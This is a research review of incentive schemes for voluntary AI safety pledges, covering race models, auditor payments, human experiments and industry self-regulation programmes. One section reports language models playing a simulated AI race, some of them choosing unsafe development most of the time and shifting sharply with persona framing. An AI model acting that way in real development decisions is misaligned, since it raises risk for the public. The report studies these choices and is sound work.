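The pledge model has no sign-up reward and no budget to divide. Slowing down a false signatory costs the institution nothing, and Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to future work. To see how a funder might divide its money, the next table replaces the speed penalty with a monetary one. It applies the large-population test for risk dominance, as in the two-player donation game, and assumes for now that joining is free. All amounts are per developer per round:

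| Risk | Two compliers earn | Two refusers earn | False signatory facing a complier earns | Penalty needed | Sign-up reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 66.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 51 | 46.2 | 91.4 | 43.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 0 | 0 |

At a risk of 0.6, the complier's payoffs in the two encounters are 51 and 0.6, and the false signatory's are 61.0 and 30.8. The false signatory's total is 40.2 higher. Because the penalty applies in both encounters, it must be at least 20.1 per round to cancel that lead. Over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, this adds up to about 13% of the prize.

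The risk-dominance test averages two different requirements. A penalty of 10 is enough to stop a lone cheat from doing better than the compliers around it, but the penalty must exceed 30 for a lone complier to do better than the false signatories around it. A funder could therefore manage with half the amount in the table if most developers already keep the pledge, but might need one and a half times that amount if cheating is widespread at the start.

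The last column is more surprising. With free joining, compliers beat refusers whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which is also the condition for the pledge to benefit the developers as a group. Sign-up money is therefore unnecessary wherever the pledge is beneficial, and the best sign-up share α is zero. At a risk of 0.2, a sign-up reward above 5.3 and a large enough penalty would get developers to join, but each would end up 10.6 per round worse off before the subsidy, so the funder would be paying for the over-regulation that the voluntary pledge was meant to avoid.

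Joining costs can change this, depending on when developers pay them. Han and colleagues describe the cost ε as a charge per round on those who offer to make the pledge. This suggests that a signatory pays even if its rival refuses, but they give no value for ε and don't mention refunds. In Han's later two-player model, by contrast, nobody pays unless the pledge takes effect. At a risk of 0.6, the two rules give these results:

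| | Cost only if the pledge takes effect | Cost for every signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ε at which compliers beat refusers without a subsidy | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| Sign-up reward needed at ε = 15 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Sign-up share α at the smallest sufficient budget, ε = 15 | 0% | 20% |

At a cost of 15, two compliers are still each 5.2 better off than two refusers. But if every signatory has to pay this cost, compliers waste enough money when paired with refusers to make signing a poor choice. A sign-up reward helps, but refunding signatories whose pledges never take effect would solve the same problem.

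The result also depends on compliers becoming unsafe when a rival refuses to sign. This threat stops a refuser from taking the whole prize. Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety in a variant where some signatories stay safe even when there is no pledge, but the punishing compliers in that variant still become unsafe.

Suppose instead that the pledge commits every signatory to stay safe whatever its rival does. At a risk of 0.6, a refuser facing a signatory then earns 61, the same as a false signatory would, while the signatory earns 0.6. Joining must now be worth an extra 20.1 per round, on top of the 20.1 needed for penalties. The smallest sufficient budget doubles to 40.2, and α rises from zero to one half. A funder would therefore need to know which kind of promise a pledge contains before choosing how to split the budget.

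### Paying the auditors

If the institution detected only 60% of broken pledges, the penalty needed at a risk of 0.6 would rise from 20.1 to 33.5 per round. A funder may therefore want to spend some of its money on better detection.

Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, adds private auditors to the race. Audits are compulsory, so the model has no pledge. An auditor can invest in good tools, which detect unsafe development 60% of the time but reduce its payoff by 1 unit, or audit without them and detect nothing. Companies caught developing unsafely must slow down to half the safe speed. The companies can tell good auditors from bad ones in advance, but the government cannot.

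Bova compares two ways of spending government money. One is a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. The other pays every auditor but takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With a payment of 1.2, as in Bova's simulations, the payoff formulas give auditors these net earnings:

| Companies are | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: cheap auditor | Refundable payment: good auditor | Refundable payment: cheap auditor |
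|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails because good auditors deter the behaviour they are paid to catch, so they earn no bounties and stop investing. Raising the bounty doesn't help. The refundable payment works if it exceeds the extra cost of a good audit and companies adapt to their auditor. Even then, auditors can become complacent once every company is safe, as the last row shows, and unsafe development may return.

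Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, find a similar weakness in a model of users, developers and regulators. Regulators who are rewarded for catching unsafe developers have less reason to do their job as developers become safer. The reward still produces some safe development if the product is not too risky for users. Regulators have a more lasting reason to do their job if users can see their records and refuse products overseen by bad regulators, because regulators' funding then depends on adoption.

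This is an argument against paying a pledge's auditors only for the violations they find. Bova's alternative still requires the government to learn about unsafe conduct that the auditor missed, which might happen only after an accident. Its benefits are also weaker with about 10 AI companies than with 50. Citing Han's work on participation, Bova adds that auditors may themselves need an incentive to take part. A funder could then have to divide money between sign-up rewards and penalties twice, once for developers and once for auditors.

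### When the public bears the harm

The strongest reason to doubt the race model's advice is that its disasters harm only the developer that took the risk. A safe rival loses nothing, and the model leaves out the public. Han, Pereira and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that the risks of an AI race fall more on individual developers or users than on everybody. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play a similar race, keeps the assumption, so a disaster wipes out only the payoff of the company that suffers it.

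The assumption has odd consequences when unsafe development is much faster. Bova gives an illustrative case in which large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. For s = 4, the lower boundary is 0.75, so in the model this risk would count as acceptable innovation and enforcement would count as over-regulation.

Harm to outsiders is easy to add. Suppose a disaster in an unsafe race costs the public h times the prize, and that each race has at most one disaster. Safe development is then better for society when

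risk > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h)

The upper boundary stays where it was, because developers do not feel the public's loss. Another possibility is that a disaster at either developer ruins both, with each unsafe developer adding its own independent risk. This moves both boundaries. For s = 1.5:

| Who bears the harm | Safety is better for society above | Safety spreads without help above |
|---|---|---|
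| Only the developer that took the risk | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Also the public, half the prize | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Also the public, equal to the prize | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Also the public, ten times the prize | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Both developers, but not the public | 0.18 | 0.71 |

If the public's loss equals the prize, developers still prefer not to sign at risks between 0.17 and 0.33, but signing would now benefit society, so a sign-up reward has a clear purpose. At a risk of 0.2, the pledge becomes worthwhile once the public's loss exceeds about 70% of the prize, which justifies the reward of 5.3 that earlier looked harmful. The reward would still be only about 7% of the budget, since the penalty has to be worth 66 per round. Cheating is most tempting when disasters are unlikely, so a pledge aimed at rare but enormous public harm would need very strong enforcement.

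Outside harm also weakens the case for sparing refusers. Their decision to stay out shows whether unsafe development is profitable for them, but profitable development may still be bad for society when it harms others. Bova reports that over-regulation matters little once outside harm is large enough, and that auditing already improves welfare much more when this harm is about 20% of the benefit from having AI sooner.

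When harm falls on both developers, they have a reason of their own to sign the pledge. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers would earn 49.3 each, slightly less than two compliers, so the pledge attracts them without a subsidy. The penalty needed at a risk of 0.6 falls from 20.1 to 11.0. Bova likewise finds that shared disasters widen the dilemma zone but make unsafe development easier to deter.

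Shared danger does not always slow a race, though. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so the expected loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Racing can therefore remain rational even when its expected value is negative. Whether danger slows the race depends on whether a developer that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely. If it expects a rival to take the same risk anyway, holding back means giving up the prize without becoming any safer.

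Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a case between these two. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, so each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan sets the model's numbers to match an illustrative scenario, not to estimate the real risk:

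| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab chooses for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the slow path would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up. The model does not include penalties, but its formulas can be used to calculate how large they would have to be. If two labs kept the pledge and the third raised its research share to 5%, the third lab's expected payoff would rise by about 70%, according to an original calculation, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to 19%. To deter this, a penalty would have to equal most of what a complying lab expects to earn from the whole race, far more than a small incentive fund could impose.

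If only one lab slows down to the coordinated pace, its rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%. A rule that applied to every lab would reduce it by about four times as much.

Labs can also offset part of a safety pledge's effect by moving faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, it falls to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, it could lower the risk without slowing the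 race.

These results count only the labs' losses. Including everyone else's would strengthen the case for slowing down, but it wouldn't change how the labs behave. The figures also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If an unrestrained race has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### Race models with a fund

No AI race model published by late 2026 appears to divide a budget between getting developers to sign a pledge and getting them to keep it. Which interventions can steer AI developers towards safety is still an open research question, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). Ogbo and colleagues do divide a budget, but the firms in their model choose between technologies and do not race.

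*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) presents the nearest recent model. A matchmaker helps pairs of labs share data, computing power and research, and charges them a fee that pays for safety research. Joining is voluntary, and labs take part because the fee is lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves. For example, suppose a deal is worth a combined 20 to two labs, which split the gain equally. If arranging it themselves costs 15, each lab gains 2.5. If they use the matchmaker and the fee is 6, each gains 7.

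The matchmaker enforces its terms by excluding labs that secretly bypass it, so those labs lose the value of future deals. The scheme therefore needs no penalty fund, and labs join for a service instead of a cash payment. Kapelko argues that subsidies for early participants could speed up the scheme but are not needed to start it, because even a single deal pays for some safety research.

The danger is that cooperation also makes the labs faster. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration, so someone would have to estimate that harm. The scheme fails if too much of the research it funds improves capabilities. A consortium that offered shared computing power as a reward for signing a safety pledge would have the same problem, since the reward could shorten the race.

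## Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that players join an agreement if joining raises their payoff, keep it if cheating doesn't, and copy whoever earns more. Laboratory experiments can test these assumptions on people playing for small sums of money. The participants are mostly students or online volunteers, so the results are only indirect evidence about companies.

### Joining and keeping an agreement

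McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, studied agreements whose members pay for their own enforcement. Students in groups of ten could each agree to produce one unit of a good. Each unit cost its producer 7 and gave everyone in the group 3. The agreement took effect only if enough students joined.

In the simplest version, three members were enough and members produced automatically. In another version, members could break their word. An enforcer then audited each member with a probability of 80% and fined violators 6, and enforcement cost each member about 8. Because of that cost, an agreement paid off only with six or more members, so the threshold was 6. A third version had the same threshold and the same total cost per member, but production was automatic again. Forty students played each version, for 52 group rounds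 in all:

| | Threshold 3, no cheating possible | Threshold 6, higher cost, no cheating possible | Threshold 6, paid enforcement, cheating possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements that took effect | 96% | 62% | 54% |
| Average membership when they did | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Members who broke the agreement | – | – | 32% |
| Units produced per group | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

In theory, the version with paid enforcement should have produced six units per group, but it produced fewer than half that. Members who kept their word earned slightly less on average than they would have with no agreement.

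Almost a third of members cheated even though the models' condition for compliance held. A violator saved 4 and faced an expected fine of 4.8, a margin of 20%. The small stakes may explain some of this, since the margin was worth only eight US cents. A company with millions at stake would presumably compare the fine with the gain more carefully. But a funder that sets its penalty just above the gain from cheating is relying on everyone to do the same. If the penalty had to be 50% above that gain, no split of the budget in the two-player example (u = 2, ε = 4) would work. McEvoy and colleagues tested only one fine, so their results don't show how large a margin people need.

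The researchers also tested the paid-enforcement version with a rule that an agreement took effect only if all ten students joined. Members cheated about as often as before, but agreements took effect more often and groups produced significantly more. The payoffs may explain the improvement. In a six-member agreement that everyone kept, a member earned about 11 and an outsider 26, so each student had good reason to wait for six others to join. When the agreement needed everyone, each student could earn about 23 with it or 8 without it.

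This supports the group models' prediction that a high threshold can partly replace a sign-up reward. It also shows a weakness in the earlier calculation of how often ten developers would all sign. That calculation treats refusals as independent, but the students could see how many others had joined, and each knew that a single refusal would prevent the agreement. However, the students all had the same payoffs, so the experiment can't show what happens when one company does better without any agreement and can veto it for the rest.

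Refundable deposits seem to depend on full participation too. In an experiment reported in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), people who joined an agreement paid a deposit and got it back if they contributed as promised. If too few joined, everyone got their deposits back at once and played an ordinary public goods game. The scheme came close to full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join, but it was far less effective and sometimes did harm when only some had to. A deposit therefore looks like a cheap substitute for a penalty fund if every developer signs, but it may not work if a few stay out.

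How much a pledge should demand may also depend on whether there is money for penalties. *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared ambitious agreements to cooperate fully with modest agreements to contribute some minimum amount. Without punishment, modest agreements did better because groups formed them more often and kept them. Groups formed ambitious agreements at the start, but a few violations were enough to make cooperation collapse. With punishment available, ambitious agreements did better and led to very high cooperation. A consortium that has spent most of its budget on sign-up rewards might therefore do better with a modest pledge. The models, however, fix the content of the pledge before anyone divides the budget.

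### Enforcement without participation

No experiment seems to have tested an institution that divides a single budget between payments for signing an agreement and penalties for breaking it. Han's central prediction, that the best share of the budget to spend on sign-up payments rises with the cost of joining, is therefore untested on people.

*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* (Aakre, Helland and Hovi, 2016) provides the closest evidence. Participants could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and not complying, as countries can with an environmental treaty. Other participants could pay to punish them. Compliance did not improve when they could punish only members who broke the agreement, but it rose significantly when they could also punish people who stayed out. Participants were also more willing to spend money on punishment when they could punish both kinds of free-rider.

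This agrees with Han's claim that participation and compliance need separate attention. In Han's model, penalties without sign-up money still make signatories comply, but few players sign. In the experiment, though, penalties did not improve compliance at all. Aakre and colleagues conclude that enforcement raises cooperation, as earlier studies found, only where participation is mandatory or people face enforcement for not taking part.

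The experiment doesn't show that sign-up rewards would solve the problem. It used punishment to get people to participate, and the organisers of a voluntary pledge have no power to punish companies that refuse. A payment for signing also makes joining more attractive relative to staying out, but people may react differently to a bonus than to a fine. The punishers in the experiment were also fellow players spending their own money. Broader powers would not make an institution with a fixed fund more willing to punish.

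Other experiments suggest that it matters who makes the rules. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee had 40 groups harvest a shared resource under conservation rules. Some groups voted on the rules and others had them imposed, and some groups of each kind could fine violators. Cooperation was strongest in groups that voted and could issue fines, and it continued after the experimenters took that power away. It was weakest in groups that had imposed rules and could issue fines. A budget spent on penalties could therefore buy more compliance for a consortium whose members wrote the pledge than for a regulator that drafted it alone. However, companies have reasons to write weak rules for themselves that players sharing a common resource do not.

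Bravo and Squazzoni describe two further experiments. In one, by Kosfeld and colleagues, groups could pay a fixed cost to set up an organisation that enforced contributions. Many did and earned more, but success depended on how productive the public good was, the number of members and whether people saw the organisation as fair. In the other, by Walker and colleagues, groups voted on a binding rule for sharing a resource, and requiring unanimity was more efficient than requiring a majority.

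A promise can also influence behavior by itself. *Leveraging the Honor Code* (2016) reports that a solemn oath of honesty, with no payment attached, raised cooperation in a public goods game by 33%. The false signatories in the models are not influenced by their promises, so the models may exaggerate how much enforcement individuals need. It is much less clear that an executive's signature makes a company keep a promise.

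McEvoy (2025), in *Paying to Punish on a free ride*, found that people who had stayed out of a coalition were as likely as its members to pay to punish a member that broke the agreement. None of the divided-budget models includes players who refuse to sign a pledge but help to enforce it. Rivals that declined to sign might well report a competitor's broken promise, perhaps to embarrass it.

### Incentives smaller than the cost of cooperating

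Bravo and Squazzoni's own experiment, with 144 students, deliberately used incentives that should not have worked. In groups of six, each student could pay 10 units to give the other five a total of 20. An institution then either fined those who did not help 5 units or paid 5 units to those who did. Refusing to help still earned more. Some students had to play every round, while others could sit a round out for nothing. The table gives the share of players who helped, leaving out those who sat out:

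| | Everyone had to play | Players could sit out |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 15% | 21% |
| Fine of 5 | 55% | 45% |
| Reward of 5 | 32% | 49% |

These payoffs have the same proportions as the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and an incentive of 0.5. With β = 0.1 and 24 players, the number in each treatment, Duong and Han's formula gives long-run cooperation of 8% without the incentive and 21% with it, whether the incentive is a fine or a reward (original calculation). The students responded more strongly than predicted to both, and much more strongly to the fine. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that even a small fine leads people to see the choice as a moral one.

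So a penalty somewhat below the cost of cooperating may still have an effect, although it is largely wasted in the models with large populations. This does not contradict the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, in which members often cheated even when the penalty was large enough, because in both experiments compliance changed gradually with the incentive instead of jumping at a threshold. However, the advantage may not last, since cooperation was declining in every treatment and ten rounds are too few to show where it would have settled.

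How often players chose to sit out matters more for voluntary pledges. Under fines, players sat out 15% of the time, and those who had cooperated least in earlier rounds did so most often. Under rewards, players sat out less than 2% of the time. Including those who sat out, 38% helped under fines and 48% under rewards (calculated for this report from the published averages). This fits the models' prediction that penalties discourage players who doubt they will comply from taking part, while rewards for compliance keep them in.

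The comparison did not hold spending equal. If a fine costs the institution as much as it takes from the player, as in Han's model, the fines in the compulsory game cost 2.25 units per player per round and the rewards cost 1.6. When players could sit out, the costs were about the same, at 2.3 for fines and 2.4 for rewards.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about firms. Students who sat out got nothing from the others' cooperation, whereas a developer outside a pledge may benefit from the signatories' cooperation. Each treatment was also a single session of 24 students who kept meeting each other in reshuffled groups. Their choices affected one another, but the statistical tests treat each student as independent, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

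Across many experiments, the difference between rewards and penalties appears smaller. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) summarizes a meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues (2011), which found that punishment had a slightly stronger effect on cooperation than rewards. It made no difference whether a central institution or the other players handed out the incentives. This average is of little use for a pledge, because Aakre and colleagues found that the effect of enforcement depends on whether people can stay out.

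### Following other people instead of the money

In most of the evolutionary models, incentives work because players copy those who earn more. Dong and colleagues tested this idea on 792 people who played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 units and chose how many to contribute. The multiplication factor r was 1.6. In the groups with incentives, an institution then rewarded or punished one player, depending on contributions. The reward or penalty was 20 units in some groups and between 16 and 25.6 in others.

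Punishment raised contributions significantly, but rewards alone did not. A scheme that used both did best, even though, like the others, it rewarded or punished only one player per group in each round. Han's model studies the two kinds of compliance incentive separately, so it cannot show whether combining them would work better for a pledge.

Dong and colleagues then estimated how each player's contribution depended on the player's own last contribution, the average of the others' last contributions, and any reward or punishment just received. Receiving a reward or punishment changed the next contribution by less than one unit out of 20 on average, and in nearly every treatment the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Punished players did contribute more afterwards, but only because they had been giving less than the others and were moving towards the group average, as unpunished low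 contributors also did.

Incentives still mattered. Groups with a punishing institution contributed more throughout, whether or not a given player had just been punished. People seem to have responded to the existence of the scheme, and only a little more to each payment or fine. Dong and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of punishment or reward can raise cooperation considerably. This suggests that a funder's penalty scheme might work with less money in reserve than Han's model requires.

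The estimates also explain why cooperation lasts in some groups and fades in others. The weight on other people's contributions was between 0.52 and 0.55 whatever the incentives. The weight on a player's own last contribution was higher with punishment, or with both instruments, than with rewards or no incentives. Contributions hold steady when the two weights add up to 1 and fall when the sum is lower, so small differences in the weight people put on their own last contribution can decide whether an agreement survives. With a sum of 0.95, a group that starts at 10 units each falls to 6 after ten rounds, while with a sum of 0.99 it is still at 9 (an original illustration).

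Dong and colleagues found no significant evidence that players copied the group member with the highest payoff or chose whatever would earn them most. They suggest that future models should have players respond to what others contribute rather than what they earn. The finding is a serious problem for the Fermi rule as a description of how people behave, and the experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants did imitate higher-earning neighbours, only partly offsets it.

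The consequences for the sign-up share α are harder to work out. In Han's model, a sign-up reward spreads signing because signatories earn more and others copy them. If people mainly follow what others do, a reward could still persuade the first few to sign, their example would bring in the rest, and the funder could perhaps stop paying rewards early. But visible cheating would spread the same way, which is a reason to keep more money for enforcement. No one has modelled how these two effects balance.

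Companies may also come closer than students to the calculating players that classical game theory assumes. A firm has staff who compare costs, and it can study a pledge for months. If so, the simple conditions for compliance, such as a penalty larger than the saving from cheating, may describe firms better than the evolutionary models' long-run percentages, which depend on imitation and chance. An experiment on individuals who decide within a minute or two can't settle this.

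### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) framed the choice as one about AI development in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

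Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The probability of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. In the theoretical race model, an unsafe winner faces the same risk however often it chose unsafe development, so occasional unsafe choices carry less risk in the experiment.

The next table shows how much this matters. Its expected payoffs are an original calculation for a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The last column gives how often people actually chose unsafe development from the second round on:

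| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two careful players earn more than eight times as much as two reckless ones, yet people chose unsafe development more than half the time. One reason may be that a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Both players can see this, and if each tries to edge ahead once, the race can easily escalate.

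Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The rate of unsafe choices differed by less than one percentage point between the two risk levels (an effect size of −0.03, where 0.2 is usually considered small), and the choice of gamble did not predict unsafe choices.

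They added the 10% treatment after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe choices were about eight percentage points more common there, a modest difference that is only just statistically significant. However, South Africans made up 69% of the people analysed in the 10% treatment and only 23% in the 60% treatment. The effect of the risk level is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

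The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that the odds of people choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after their rival had done so, which would turn a 50% chance into 70%. People who began with an unsafe choice also made somewhat more unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and it doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe choices. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players chose safe development in the previous round. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it disappears if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to be unsafe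 again.

Even the estimated influence of the rival's last move depends on the method. In the registered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only about a third, just short of statistical significance. That baseline may hide some real influence, because the experimenters matched partners at random and any lasting similarity between them probably arose during play. The true effect could lie between the two estimates.

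Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results, using four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. With strong selection, this model predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, according to the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Participants' actual choices were far from these figures. The best fit needed frequent random switching and a selection intensity of only 0.01, at which a player copies someone who earned 10 units more just 52.5% of the time. The model therefore matches the data mainly by giving payoffs very little influence, which is consistent with what Dong and colleagues found.

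The race had no pledge, institution or incentive budget, so it doesn't test how to divide money between rewards and penalties. It does suggest that two players can abandon safety even when both would do much better by staying careful. If companies respond to each other's unsafe moves in a similar way, one company that refuses to sign or breaks its pledge would raise the total risk by more than its own share. This would raise the value of signing up the last holdout and, equally, of catching the first violation.

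These results are hard to generalize to companies. The players were anonymous strangers, 28 years old on average, who played once for a £2 prize and were accountable to no one. An AI company has a reputation, shareholders, regulators, and staff who may object. It also risks harming other people, whereas in the experiment only the winner could be harmed. Fernández Domingos and Han list most of these limits and propose testing monitoring, liability and safety commitments next.

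### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported the same race with language models as the players. Each of seven models supplied 60 sequences of play, which the researchers compared with 340 from the human experiment. The shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds included:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
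| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but that is weak evidence that it plays like a person. People's choices covered almost the whole range from always safe to always unsafe, while most models' choices fell within a narrow band. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among people, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Sixty games by one model are more like one player observed 60 times than like 60 different companies.

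The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This was closer to the calculating player of classical theory than anything the people did, but the result comes from one model under one set of instructions.

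Instructions can easily change such a policy. The researchers gave some models descriptions of the company's executive that ranged from cautious to bold. The boldest description led to more unsafe choices than the most cautious one, by between 50 and 98 percentage points depending on the model. By contrast, people's own willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. An experimenter who uses language models to represent companies therefore has to decide how bold each company is, and that decision largely determines the result.

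A model may also give sensible-looking answers without understanding the game. In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. This model is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so its errors are weak evidence of what they can do. However, the researchers did not give the other players the same test, and a list of moves doesn't show whether a player understood the incentives. This is a particular problem for studying a divided budget, because the question is how players weigh rewards against penalties.

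The way the game was presented also affected Qwen's choices. When the researchers gave it a card with the correct payoffs for the current round, its unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the game was unchanged. In a separate test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then shifted the model's choices by up to 34 percentage points when P was the safe option, but made no difference when Q was.

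Races with three, four and five players are especially relevant because there are so few frontier developers, and the human experiment tested only pairs. The rate of unsafe development showed no clear pattern as the number of players rose. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so even these small differences may not be caused by competition.

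Language models could still be useful for testing an experiment's instructions before researchers pay people to take part. Comparing sign-up rewards with penalties under one budget would require many combinations of α, joining cost and threshold, and a cheap trial run with models could show which combinations players are likely to misread. The experiment itself would then need human participants, preferably including some who have made this kind of decision for a company.

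## How voluntary pledges have worked in practice

Companies have joined voluntary programmes for decades, mostly in environmental policy, and researchers have compared some members with companies that stayed out. These programmes show who joins when joining is easy and whether members then behave differently, although they did not divide a fixed budget between sign-up rewards and penalties.

### Chemicals, electricity and diabetes care

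The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association made every member adopt six codes of practice, including ones on pollution prevention and emergency planning. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

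In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members across 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity and adjusting for the size and type of plant. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. In two of the four main analyses they improved more slowly, but this gap was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities.

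The comparison may understate what the programme achieved. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

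The Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry that ran from 1995 to 2000, was just as easy to join. Each utility chose its own target for greenhouse gases, reported on it yearly and could leave without penalty. The industry hoped that signing would prevent regulation, and the department suggested that early cuts might later earn credits under a permit system.

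Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities that could join a voluntary programme. At the launch 62 joined, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Only the early joiners did significantly better than non-participants on emissions per unit of electricity, and the programme had no detectable effect across all joiners. The late joiners had previously invested less in pollution controls than the utilities that never joined, which suggests that they joined more for the reputation than to cut emissions.

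To correct for selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated each utility's chances of joining early, late or never, then related these chances to its emissions. This works only if some factors behind joining, such as political pressure, have no other effect on emissions, which is doubtful. The analysis also does not control for each utility's initial emission rate, so the early joiners may have been cleaner all along.

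An Italian study of diabetes care comes closest to comparing payments for participation with payments for compliance, although its labels are misleading. In 2003, family doctors in the region of Emilia-Romagna could earn "pay for participation" by taking responsibility for diabetic patients' care, and "pay for compliance" by attending meetings or following clinical guidelines. In *Economic incentives in general practice*, Lippi Bruni, Nobilio and Ugolini (2009) found that patients had fewer emergencies from high blood sugar if their doctor earned a larger share of income from pay for participation. Pay for compliance made no significant difference.

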